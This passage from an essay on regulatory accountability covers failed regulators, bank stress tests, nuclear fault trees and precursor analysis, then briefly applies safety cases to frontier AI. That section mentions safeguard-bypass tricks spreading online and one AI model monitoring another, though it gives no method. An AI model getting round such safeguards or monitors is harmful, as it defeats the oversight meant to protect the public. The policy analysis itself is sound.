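One proposed explanation is stress. People who answer for results they can't fully control become anxious and think more rigidly, while people who answer for their reasoning know they will be safe if they can defend it. This should matter a great deal to a nuclear inspector, who controls little of what determines whether an accident happens.

The experimental results are mixed. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required more holistic judgment. Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real organisations. Participants usually had no idea what kind of reasoning the experimenter would approve of, so they had to anticipate every possible objection. Real agencies have manuals, so an official who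 knows exactly what the auditor will check can meet those requirements without thinking any further. If the manual is wrong, process accountability rewards officials for following it anyway.

The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently, which could explain some of the advantage of process accountability. Participants accountable for process often had an interview about their thinking, which suggests respect, while some of those accountable for outcomes only received a bonus for accuracy.

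This evidence supports reviewing a regulator's process by having a knowledgeable outsider ask officials unpredictable questions about why they made a difficult decision. It gives much less support to counting completed forms.

### Why good officials make bad choices

Accountability can make decisions worse even if the people judging are perfectly rational. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) give the example of a US transport secretary deciding whether to require rear-facing cameras in all new cars. The cameras have a 50% chance of being worth requiring. The secretary knows whether they are, but the president does not. The secretary is equally likely to be public-spirited or "captured", meaning loyal to the car industry. A captured secretary never requires cameras. A public-spirited one wants to choose the right policy but also to keep the job.

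Suppose public-spirited secretaries always do the right thing. The president can then be sure that any secretary who requires cameras is public-spirited. If the secretary doesn't require them, the probability of capture rises from one half to two thirds. A public-spirited secretary who cares enough about keeping the job will therefore require cameras even when they are a waste of money. The share of correct decisions then falls from 75% to 50%.

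This temptation grows with suspicion. If the president had started with a 10% suspicion of capture, a decision not to regulate would raise it to 18%, which a good secretary could probably survive. If a scandal had already raised the suspicion to 80%, the same decision would raise it to 89%, while requiring cameras would still remove it. The new head of a regulator is in this position after a disaster that people blame on capture. A captured official would also say that a plant is safe, so even when that finding is honest, keeping the plant closed is safer for the new head's career.

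In calm years, regulators are tempted to do too little. In another of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, all officials mean well but some are more competent. Experts always know the right policy, while ordinary officials get it right 75% of the time. Officials can look competent by doing what the public already expects to be right.

Their example can be adapted to a quiet industry. Suppose the public thinks there is a 10% chance that a plant needs an expensive new safeguard, and that half of all officials are experts. Experts would order the safeguard 10% of the time. Ordinary officials would order it 30% of the time, mostly because of false alarms. The public would therefore think an official who orders it has a 25% chance of being an expert, and one who doesn't has a 56% chance. But when an ordinary official sees a warning sign, the danger has a 25% chance of being real. If an accident would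 cost a hundred times as much as the safeguard, the official should clearly order it, even though doing so would hurt the official's reputation.

In both examples, nobody later finds out whether the decision was right, which is nearly true for a regulator of rare disasters. Gersen and Stephenson suggest giving officials longer terms, limiting what outsiders see of their decisions, delegating to a more independent body or adding an overseer. But a long term protects a captured official as well as an honest one, and the two warn that oversight sometimes makes the distortion worse.

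### When an intervention hides the outcome

If someone steps in before a possible disaster, nobody learns whether it would have happened otherwise. Foarta and Sugaya (2017), in *Unification versus Separation of Regulatory Institutions*, model this with a bank supervisor and a central bank. The supervisor can make a crisis less likely by working harder, but the public can't see how hard it works. Better supervisors find this work easier. Before the outcome is known, the central bank can pay for a rescue, which costs less than a crisis but is wasted if no crisis was coming. The public sees a rescue, a crisis or neither, and judges from this whether the supervisor is good.

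If supervision is part of the central bank, the bank gets early but sometimes wrong information about whether a crisis is coming, and it mounts a rescue whenever that information points to one. If the two institutions are separate, the central bank gets no warning and does not intervene. Sharing information therefore prevents some crises, but the supervisor works less hard, because a false alarm can trigger a rescue that hides a good result. The public also learns less about the supervisor, so a poor one may stay in place for longer.

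A rescue can hide whether a crisis would have happened, which makes the supervisor harder to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis threatens in 10% of years under a good supervisor and 40% under a poor one. The warning that triggers a rescue is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not a crisis is coming, and the public initially thinks the supervisor is equally likely to be good or poor. After a rescue, the public should put the chance that the supervisor is good at 30%. Without the rescue, that estimate would have fallen to 20% after a crisis or risen to 60% after a quiet year. Half of all rescues under the good supervisor would be unnecessary, but each would still damage the supervisor's reputation.

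Foarta and Sugaya find that the best arrangement changes over time. The public does best with a single institution when the supervisor's reputation is very low or very high, because there is little left to learn, and with separate institutions when it is in between. The model leaves out the burden of reorganising, which can occupy an agency for years.

The problem extends beyond banks. When a nuclear authority closes a reactor because of a suspected crack, the owner can always say that there would have been no accident if the reactor had stayed open.

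### Four regulators that failed

Governments often respond to a major regulatory failure by abolishing the regulator.

| Regulator | Failure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Building Industry Authority | Thousands of new homes leaked and rotted, causing a public scandal in 2002 | A government department, under a new Building Act in 2004 |
| US Minerals Management Service | The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an 87-day spill | Separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety, complete by 2011 |
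| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 | The Nuclear Regulation Authority, in 2012 |
| UK Financial Services Authority | Northern Rock, Royal Bank of Scotland and other banks needed rescuing in 2007–08 | A prudential regulator inside the Bank of England and a separate conduct regulator, in 2013 |

In New Zealand, an expert group and a parliamentary inquiry both blamed the whole system of building control. According to May, they found that the building code set goals for builders but gave little detail on keeping water out, and it had no approved method for making a building weathertight. The law did not require inspections during construction. Many private certifiers were poorly trained, and developers could choose between them and the local council, so approval standards fell. Both inquiries still supported regulation by general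 goals. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance.

The 2004 act addressed several of these faults, notably by introducing licences for builders and accreditation for councils. Its results were hard to judge because damage from the old system was still appearing. In 2009 consultants working for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, more than twice the highest figure reported in 2002.

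On 2 April 2010 President Obama, defending a plan for more offshore drilling, said that modern oil rigs generally don't cause spills. Deepwater Horizon exploded eighteen days later. A presidential commission blamed poor management by BP and its contractors. It also blamed the Minerals Management Service, which was supposed to police drilling while collecting billions of dollars from it. The commission found that the service lacked money and expertise, and that its rules did not require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread.

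The reorganisation separated the officials who collected the money from those who inspected the rigs. The commission had wanted to go further and create a more independent safety agency under a director with a fixed term. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. There was no comparable blowout in American waters in the decade after the disaster, just as there had been none in the decade before.

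In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called Fukushima a man-made disaster. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could leave the plant without electricity, and neither had made sure that anyone dealt with the danger.

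The new authority has been much more willing to refuse approval. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This independence is an improvement, but Japan's caution after the accident also did harm. The country had no reactors running from September 2013 to August 2015. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to use less energy in cold weather, and that this killed more people than the accident. The regulator was not solely responsible, since courts and local governments also kept reactors closed. But few people blamed anyone for those deaths, which can be seen only in statistics.

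In 2009 Adair Turner, chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, reviewed the agency's failings. He found that its supervisors had trusted markets to correct themselves and had concentrated on individual banks instead of the whole system. They had checked that banks had proper structures and reporting procedures but had not sufficiently questioned whether the banks' business plans were sound. A bank could therefore pass every procedural check while taking enormous risks, which is the weakness that Patil and colleagues worry about in process accountability.

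Britain had tried the new arrangement before, with the Bank of England supervising banks until the late 1990s. Foarta and Sugaya recount that the main argument for moving supervision elsewhere was that a central bank might be too soft on weak banks. The main reason for moving it back was that the Bank and the Financial Services Authority had not shared enough information during the crisis. Both arguments were reasonable, and each was already known when the other prevailed. The new conduct regulator soon had a failure of its own. A 2020 review by the former judge Elizabeth Gloster found that it had not effectively supervised London Capital & Finance, an investment firm whose collapse hit more than 11,000 bondholders.

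Replacing a regulator therefore seems to help when it removes the fault that caused the failure, as it did most clearly in Japan. A new name and structure do little to help inspectors who lack skills or money, and reorganisation takes time they could spend inspecting.

All four regulators also faced pressure to favour goals other than safety. American officials wanted drilling revenue, Japan's ministry wanted nuclear power, British politicians wanted London to attract banks, and New Zealand's councils wanted development. These conflicts were visible years before the disasters. But inquiries study only the regulators that failed, and many others have similar conflicts without a disaster. Finding out how much such conflicts matter would require examining those other regulators just as closely.

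### A fair review

The same procedure can serve after a disaster and in years without one. For a nuclear authority, it might work as follows.

1. The legislature sets the criteria when it creates the authority. It writes down how quickly inspectors must act on a known defect, for example, and how they should weigh a small risk against the cost of closing a plant. Without this, critics can always find some rule after an accident that the authority should have had.

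2. Reviewers reconstruct what officials could have known at the time. They collect dated warnings, memos and budget requests and read them in order, starting well before the accident. They also give outside engineers a dozen anonymous files on similar plants, including the one that failed, and ask which decisions look worrying. If the engineers pick out the failed plant, its inspectors probably missed something visible. If they are equally worried about all twelve, the fault lies in the whole system, and dismissing one plant's inspectors won't fix it. A famous accident is hard to disguise, so the engineers may need to come from abroad or see only part of each file.

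3. Reviewers separate bad luck from neglect. They ask whether the authority had considered this kind of accident, whether its estimate of the risk was reasonable, and whether it acted on what it knew. Even the good authority in the earlier calculation had an 8% chance of a major accident within forty years. If the authority had studied a danger carefully and the remaining risk was within the limit set by law, the accident may be bad luck, and the legislature should reconsider the limit. If officials had known about the danger for five years and done nothing, as at Fukushima, it is neglect.

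4. Reviewers repeat the exercise every few years, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They choose decisions at random and include orders to close plants as well as permission to run them, so that they can detect excessive caution as well as laxity. When the authority has ordered an owner to replace a suspect pipe, engineers should cut the old one open. If it was badly cracked, the authority has evidence that its order was needed. If dozens of replaced pipes turn out to be sound, it is probably being too strict.

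The hardest part may be getting anyone to pay attention to a review in a quiet year. A legislature can make attention more likely by scheduling the review just before a decision it has to make anyway, such as whether to reappoint the head of the authority.

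## Setting a safety standard that can be checked in advance

Reviewers can judge whether an accident was bad luck only if somebody decided beforehand how much risk was acceptable. Elected politicians can make that decision, and the regulator can turn it into conditions that inspectors can measure, such as how large a loss a bank must be able to absorb. Outsiders can then use this checkable standard, a level of safety or resilience set in advance, to assess the regulator without waiting for a disaster.

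### How many banking crises to tolerate

*Microprudential versus Macroprudential Supervision* (Tucker, 2015) proposes a "standard for resilience" for the financial system, which states how large a shock the system must withstand while still providing payments, credit and insurance. Tucker compares this resilience to common grazing land. When other banks are careful, each bank can profit by quietly taking more risk, and together they use up the resilience that protects them all. By 2007 so little was left that trouble in the fairly small American market for risky mortgages set off the crisis. The public can't make the banks pay afterwards, because by then they have no money.

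The standard has three inputs:

- how much risk of a crisis the public will tolerate
- how often large losses hit the system, and how large they are
- how those losses spread from one institution to others

Economists can study the losses from a financial crisis and how they spread, but how much to tolerate is a political choice. Most economists think that higher inflation brings no extra growth in the long run, so few people mind if central bankers define price stability themselves, as they do in the euro area. Nobody knows whether a country can have financial stability without giving up growth. Strict limits on borrowing might prevent crises but leave the country poorer. Tucker concludes that elected politicians must choose the standard or at least endorse it.

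Cecchetti and Tucker, in *Is There Macroprudential Policy without International Cooperation?*, express the tolerance as two numbers, the probability of a crisis and its severity. They infer from public anger after the last crisis that a financial collapse should happen no more than about once every 70 years. Even at that rate, someone could expect to live through two collapses, one as a young worker and one as a pensioner. But they doubt that people would pay for a system safe enough to collapse only once in a thousand years.

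A regulator could not prove from its record that it had met the 70-year limit, because by the rule of three that would take about 210 years without a crisis. Cecchetti and Tucker therefore want authorities to work backwards from the limit to things they can observe, such as how much capital banks have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Tucker (2016), in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, points out that shocks cause larger losses where labour markets are inflexible or public finances are badly run, so meeting the same limit there requires banks to have more capital.

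### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Bank regulators usually turn a safety goal into a standard they can check in advance by using a stress test, which estimates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession. Suppose a parliament wants banks to survive the kind of recession that comes once in 70 years. Supervisors decide that this means 10% unemployment and a 30% fall in house prices. One bank has lent £60 billion to homebuyers and £40 billion to companies, and its capital is £9 billion, or 9% of its lending. The supervisors want its capital to be at least 5% of its lending after the recession, so that people will still trust it with their money.

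| | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Capital before the recession | 9.0 |
| Losses on 3% of mortgage lending | −1.8 |
| Losses on 8% of company lending | −3.2 |
| Losses when other banks sell assets in a hurry and push down prices | −1.5 |
| Income during the recession | +1.0 |
| Capital after the recession | 3.5 |

The bank would finish £1.5 billion short. To pass, it needs £10.5 billion of capital before the recession starts, so its requirement is 10.5% of its lending. Anyone can compare that figure with the bank's next published accounts.

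The requirement depends on all three inputs. If supervisors expected the bank to lose 5% of its mortgage lending, the requirement would rise to 11.7%. If they ignored the hurried sales by other banks, it would fall to 9% and the bank would pass. If politicians tolerated more frequent crises, supervisors could assume a milder recession, and one that halved all the losses would lower the requirement to 7.25%.

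In *Building an Effective Financial Stability Policy Framework*, Demekas treats the US Federal Reserve's stress tests as an example of an arbitrary but openly stated tolerance for risk. Under a rule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2013, unemployment in the harshest scenario rises by three to five percentage points or to at least 10%, whichever is greater. Outsiders can argue about whether that is harsh enough by comparing it with actual US unemployment, which peaked at 10% in 2009 and at nearly 15% in April 2020.

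Demekas warns that stress tests can create a false sense of security, because a bank that could survive one kind of shock may fail under another. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve had not yet started stress-testing the bank, but a test might well have missed the problem, because the Fed's harshest scenario in 2022 assumed falling interest rates.

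Most bank rules don't state how much risk is tolerable. The Basel standards, which set minimum capital for banks internationally, must leave some probability of a crisis. Cecchetti and Tucker, who both held senior posts in the institutions that shaped the latest version, acknowledge that nobody has explained or debated that probability. Voters therefore can't find out how much safety a bank's capital requirement provides, even though they can find out whether the bank meets it.

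### America's nuclear safety goals

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publicly stated how much risk it would tolerate from nuclear plants. Under its goals, plants should be no more dangerous than competing ways of generating electricity and should not add significantly to the other risks people face. It also set two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of dying of cancer caused by a plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from other causes. If about 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, the limit for prompt deaths is 1 in 2 million a year.

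Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers use an intermediate measure called core-damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that a reactor's fuel will overheat and suffer severe damage. The usual American benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage does not always harm the public. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material.

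The safety goals are a policy statement that guides the NRC when it writes rules, so the benchmark does not legally bind plant owners. According to NRC (2000), an advisory committee recommended in 1998 that core-damage frequency become a fundamental goal, set at 1 in 10,000. The agency's staff later proposed a weaker version, a goal of preventing severe core damage with no figure attached, but the NRC's commissioners rejected it.

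The number still affects decisions. Under guidance the NRC first issued in 1998, an owner who wants to change a plant's licence can submit a calculation of how the change would affect core-damage frequency. If the increase is less than 1 in a million a year, the NRC will generally consider the change. If the increase is larger, up to 1 in 100,000, the owner must also show that the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. Some other countries treat similar figures as formal limits.

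The goals also leave out much of what people fear about nuclear accidents. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes after Fukushima, but radiation killed nobody promptly, so a regulator could meet the limit on prompt deaths even if an accident emptied whole towns.

### How a fault tree works

Engineers calculate core-damage frequency through probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of individual parts into an estimate for the whole plant. One of their main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes.

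Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps, and a separate pump driven by steam. The fuel overheats only if all three fail.

The analyst starts with one generator. It might fail because its starter battery is flat (1% of the time), its fuel pump is broken (0.5%) or a mechanic has taken it apart for maintenance (0.5%). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets about 2%. Suppose the steam pump fails 5% of the time. Core damage requires several failures together, so the analyst multiplies:

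0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000001

This route to core damage should therefore occur about once in a million years. The analyst repeats the calculation for burst pipes, fires and other possible causes, then adds the results to get the plant's core-damage frequency.

Maintenance records can confirm the 2%, but the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.23%, and core damage becomes nearly six times as likely. Adding a once-in-1,000-years flood that cuts off the grid and disables both generators and the steam pump's controls raises the estimate to slightly more than 1 in 1,000 a year. That is a thousand times the original figure, although every component is as reliable as before.

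Good analysts include shared causes of failure and operators' mistakes in their models, and they look for flood risks. But it is hard for them to know when they have found everything important.

### One accident every 25 years

A limit on the risk from each reactor does not limit the total risk. The world has more than 400 power reactors. If 400 reactors each just met the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be on average 400 / 10,000 = 0.04 cases of core damage a year, or one every 25 years. With three times as many reactors, there would be one about every eight years. A legislature that wants to limit the total risk must also consider how many reactors it will allow.

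The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000 we would expect two cases of core damage. There have been three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is somewhat worse than the benchmark, but not clearly inconsistent with it, since the chance of three or more at that rate is about 32%. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately, or including smaller meltdowns at early reactors, makes the record look worse. The estimates mentioned earlier, of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, would mean one every three to nine years among 400 reactors.

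The record is much harder to reconcile with the figures experts gave for actual plants. Downer (2013) reports in *Disowning Fukushima* that before 2011 people often put the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If that were right, the chance of three or more severe accidents so far would have been about 1 in 900.

The French manufacturer Areva calculated that an EPR, a newer reactor design, would suffer core damage once every 1.6 million years. At that rate, there would be one case every 4,000 years if all 400 of the world's reactors were EPRs. Only a handful of EPRs are running, so their record can neither support nor refute this figure.

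### When the model is wrong

People have doubted these calculations since they were first made. The NRC's 1975 reactor safety study, WASH-1400, was the first to estimate the accident risk of whole plants in this way. According to Downer, the preferred contractor, Brookhaven National Laboratory, had refused to use the method, arguing that the data were so meagre that predicting probabilities would be "charlatanism". The NRC found another contractor. In 1978 a review group sponsored by the NRC found that the new studies did not sufficiently emphasise their uncertainties, and the NRC withdrew its support for the overall risk figure.

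Analysts usually give a range around their estimate, but the range covers only the uncertainties they have thought of. Suppose their model puts the risk of an accident at 1 in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something important and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Making the generators more reliable in the model would hardly change the overall risk. Nobody knows whether 1% is the right allowance, which is why Downer thinks such estimates give politicians little reason to assume that an accident will not happen.

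A reassuring number can also discourage preparation. At Fukushima, according to Downer, operators had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater. A Japanese minister testified in 2012 that the nuclear regulator had rejected international standards for disaster response because it feared adopting them would undermine public trust.

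Experts can also defend an estimate after it has failed. After Fukushima, according to Downer, experts dismissed the accident as irrelevant to other plants. Some also said that the plant had not really failed, because the tsunami was larger than the one its designers had planned for. Others argued that the estimate would have been right if people had followed the rules, or that engineers had since corrected the mistake. Each argument may be partly true, but if experts can explain away any accident, no one can be held to account under the standard.

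The basis for such a standard is weaker still in finance. Barwell (2017) argues in *Building on Incomplete Foundations* that financial stability policy lacks both a reliable model of the system and a clear enough objective, which leaves policymakers without genuine accountability. In *No model and no loss function is not a recipe*, Barwell explains that officials need a model to predict what a new rule will do. They also need a "loss function", a measure of how bad each outcome is compared with the others, to tell whether the rule has made things better or worse.

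A standard like Tucker's would give regulators much of the objective they lack, but not a model of how the financial system behaves. Demekas agrees that economists have no comprehensive theory of this. They do not even know whether competition makes banking safer. It may push banks to take more risks, but it may also lower interest rates, which would help borrowers repay. Studies from different countries have produced conflicting results.

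### What a disputed number is good for

These objections show that meeting a numerical standard does not prove that the public faces only the risk it agreed to. But a disputed estimate can still be useful, because producing it requires officials to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated.

WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor safety, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, a valve stuck open, and became serious because operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. The study's overall risk figure was unreliable, but its ranking of the dangers could have directed attention to small faults and operator error.

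Written assumptions also let people see when a standard needs to change. In 2015 the Bank of England decided that British banks needed capital of around 11% of their assets, weighted by risk. Demekas notes that this was deliberately lower than some other estimates. The Bank justified the lower figure by arguing that Britain had better ways to deal with failing banks and would separate everyday banking from riskier business. If a later government weakens that separation, opponents can cite the Bank's reasoning to argue that banks need more capital.

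Downer wants governments to treat risk assessments as "contestable judgments" instead of objective truths. A regulator can do that and still publish a number, so the dispute with him is narrower than it first appears. Demekas similarly recommends using imperfect measures of financial risk, with thresholds that trigger action, alongside regular questioning by parliament or an independent council.

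A safety standard can be checked in advance only if the regulator publishes its assumptions and admits its doubts. In 2004 the NRC advised its staff to avoid saying "I cannot guarantee" when talking to the public. It would be better to publish the estimate as a range and name the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong. The regulator should also say in advance what would count as a failure of the estimate. For example, it could commit to revising the model if generators fail twice as often as assumed, or if any plant has a flood that the model treats as a once-in-10,000-years event.

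Responsibility then becomes easier to divide. Politicians are responsible for the level of risk they chose, and the regulator for checking that plants meet the conditions and that its own assumptions still fit the evidence. Voters can find out who made which decision, even though neither politicians nor the regulator can be sure that the true risk is as low as the calculated one.

### The operator's case for safety

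Some regulators ask operators to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A safety case can include risk calculations, test results, engineering drawings and descriptions of how people will work.

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift, not knowing this, started the pump, and gas escaped and ignited. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator should have to show the regulator that it had identified and controlled the major dangers on its platform.

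One claim in such a case might be that the crew could survive a gas fire. The operator would divide this into smaller claims, such as that everyone can hear the alarm and that the shelter can withstand the fire until help arrives. It would support each with evidence, perhaps measurements of the alarm's volume and a fire test of the shelter. An inspector can challenge any part of this argument, for instance by asking what happens if the fire blocks the stairs to the shelter.

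British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The country's safety regulator has also published rough limits. It generally regards a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. An operator therefore has to keep risks within these limits and explain why it cannot reasonably reduce them further.

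Operators may hide their reasoning when a safety standard gives them no idea of what is reasonable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how European officials insisted that makers of medical devices reduce every risk "as far as possible", whatever the cost. Companies could not tell when to stop, and some consultants advised them to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The European Commission had proposed the same wording for AI systems in sensitive uses such as education and policing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

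The operator that writes the safety case also wants permission to operate. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case should have revealed the design flaws that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. How far a safety case can be trusted depends on how well it has been challenged, so the regulator needs staff who can challenge it.

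### Can frontier AI have a number?

Several researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors described four main arguments that a developer could make. The developer could argue that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, that it would behave well even without safeguards, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The argument from incapability is the easiest to test, because evaluators can give the model dangerous tasks and see whether it fails. As models improve, developers will no longer be able to make this argument and will have to rely more on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, which are harder to establish.

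A legislature could also set a numerical limit today. For example, it could require that the yearly risk of a model helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack stay below 1 in 10,000. But a regulator would have trouble finding out whether a model meets that limit.

Suppose analysts estimate that 100 people a year will seek a model's help with such an attack, that its safeguards will fail to stop 1 in 1,000 of them, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who get help will succeed because of it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. But nobody has good data on how many people will try or how many would succeed. If each of the three figures could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and a regulator could not tell whether the model was within the limit.

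The figures may not be independent either. One person's trick for getting past the safeguards can spread online and work for everybody. If a developer uses one AI model to monitor another and trained both in similar ways, both may miss the same danger, much as one flood can disable two generators. For harm that begins with the model's own behaviour, analysts have no agreed list of the ways it could happen, which they need to start a fault tree.

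No numerical limit on catastrophic risk from frontier AI can therefore be used today as a pass-or-fail test. Leonie Koessler and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They suggested that developers use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and then base most decisions on those thresholds. A stated limit would still be useful for this, because whoever set it would have to say how much danger the thresholds are supposed to allow.

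A regulator can also set a numerical standard for the part of the calculation that it can test. In the example, it could require safeguards to stop at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent attempts without a success would support the claim that the safeguards meet this standard. The testers would have to be as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model or its safeguards.

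## Using near misses and tests as evidence

Reactor meltdowns are too rare to judge a regulator by, but every year pumps fail, pipes leak and storms cut plants off from the grid. An event like this is called a precursor if it could have led to a disaster had further safeguards failed. Precursors are much more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence about a regulator much sooner.

In the earlier example, a good nuclear authority had an accident every 500 years and a poor one every 50. An observer needed 164 years without an accident to be 95% sure that an authority was good. Suppose there are 100 precursors for every accident. The good authority then has a precursor every five years on average, and the poor one has two a year. The observer can be 95% sure after 20 months without a precursor.

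This works only if the authority notices its precursors. If the poor authority notices one in ten, it will record one every five years, the same rate as a good authority that notices them all.

### How the NRC analyses a precursor

The review group that criticised WASH-1400 in 1978 also urged the NRC to learn more from events at working plants. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the next year, soon after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works.

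1. When something goes wrong at a plant, the owner sends the NRC an event report. The programme receives roughly 100 to 200 a year.
2. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory screen out about 85% of them. They keep events such as the failure of an emergency generator.
3. An NRC analyst takes a risk model of that plant, built from fault trees, and changes it to match the event. Whatever failed gets a failure probability of 1. The other safeguards keep their usual probabilities, adjusted for anything the event revealed about them.
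4. The model gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted.
5. A second analyst and a manager check the work. The owner gets 30 days to comment on any precursor, and then the NRC publishes the analysis.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage, given the event, is at least 1 in a million. An event at or above 1 in 1,000 is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. In 1998 the agency's commissioners said this analysis must stay independent of licensing, so that the officials who approve plants do not assess the consequences of their own approvals.

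The earlier fault tree shows how the calculation works. If a storm cuts a plant's power, core damage still requires both generators and the steam pump to fail, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 50,000. If a mechanic has taken one generator apart that day, the probability rises to 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. That makes the event a significant precursor, even if the other generator starts at once and nobody outside the plant notices anything.

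### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel when one of the nozzles came loose. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not designed for the job, was left to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The repair crew found the cavity by chance, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons from the event. The owner concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

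Later that year the owner found two more problems. If the vessel had burst, emergency pumps would have had to draw the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and return it to the reactor. Loose paint and insulation could have clogged the sump, and debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates the combined danger over the year before the discovery. The most likely route to core damage began with a large break in the lid, which had a probability of about 2.6%. There was then a 20% chance that the sump would clog and an 80% chance that operators could not get round the problem:

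0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0042

Another route began with a medium-sized break, which had a 1.5% chance of occurring. The high-pressure pumps would certainly have failed, leaving a 6% chance that operators would not cool the reactor quickly enough to prevent core damage. Multiplying these gives about 0.9 in 1,000. After adding the remaining routes and subtracting the plant's normal risk, the NRC arrived at 6 in 1,000 for the year, roughly the risk Davis-Besse would normally accumulate in a century. If about 170 plants had each spent a year in that condition, we would expect one to suffer core damage.

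The damaged lid alone would have added about 6 in 10,000 to the risk, the sump 1 in a million and the pumps 3 in a million. Together, the faults added about ten times the sum of those figures, because the plant would have needed the sump and the pumps if the lid had burst.

The estimate is rough. Experts had to judge how fast the cavity had grown, and other plausible assumptions about the lid and the sump give estimates ranging from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. But all of these are above the threshold for a significant precursor.

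In late 2001 the NRC let Davis-Besse run for about six weeks past the date by which it wanted the nozzles inspected. The 2005 analysis puts the risk of those six weeks at about 6 in a million, a thousandth of the full figure, counting only the danger officials knew about, that a cracked nozzle might shoot out. The shorter period accounts for a factor of about eight in that difference, and the cavity, the sump and the pumps account for the rest. To judge fairly the decision to let the plant run, a reviewer should start from the smaller number and ask whether officials should have known more. The larger number is more suitable for judging how well the NRC's inspections worked, since rust and boric acid had been visible on the lid in 2000.

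### Reading a near miss as good news

Someone could also find Davis-Besse reassuring, since acid ate through the lid and the reactor still held. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations often reason this way because they count near misses as successes. In one of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through weather that might damage it. Everyone saw the same failure data, but those who also learned about earlier near misses felt safer and took more risk.

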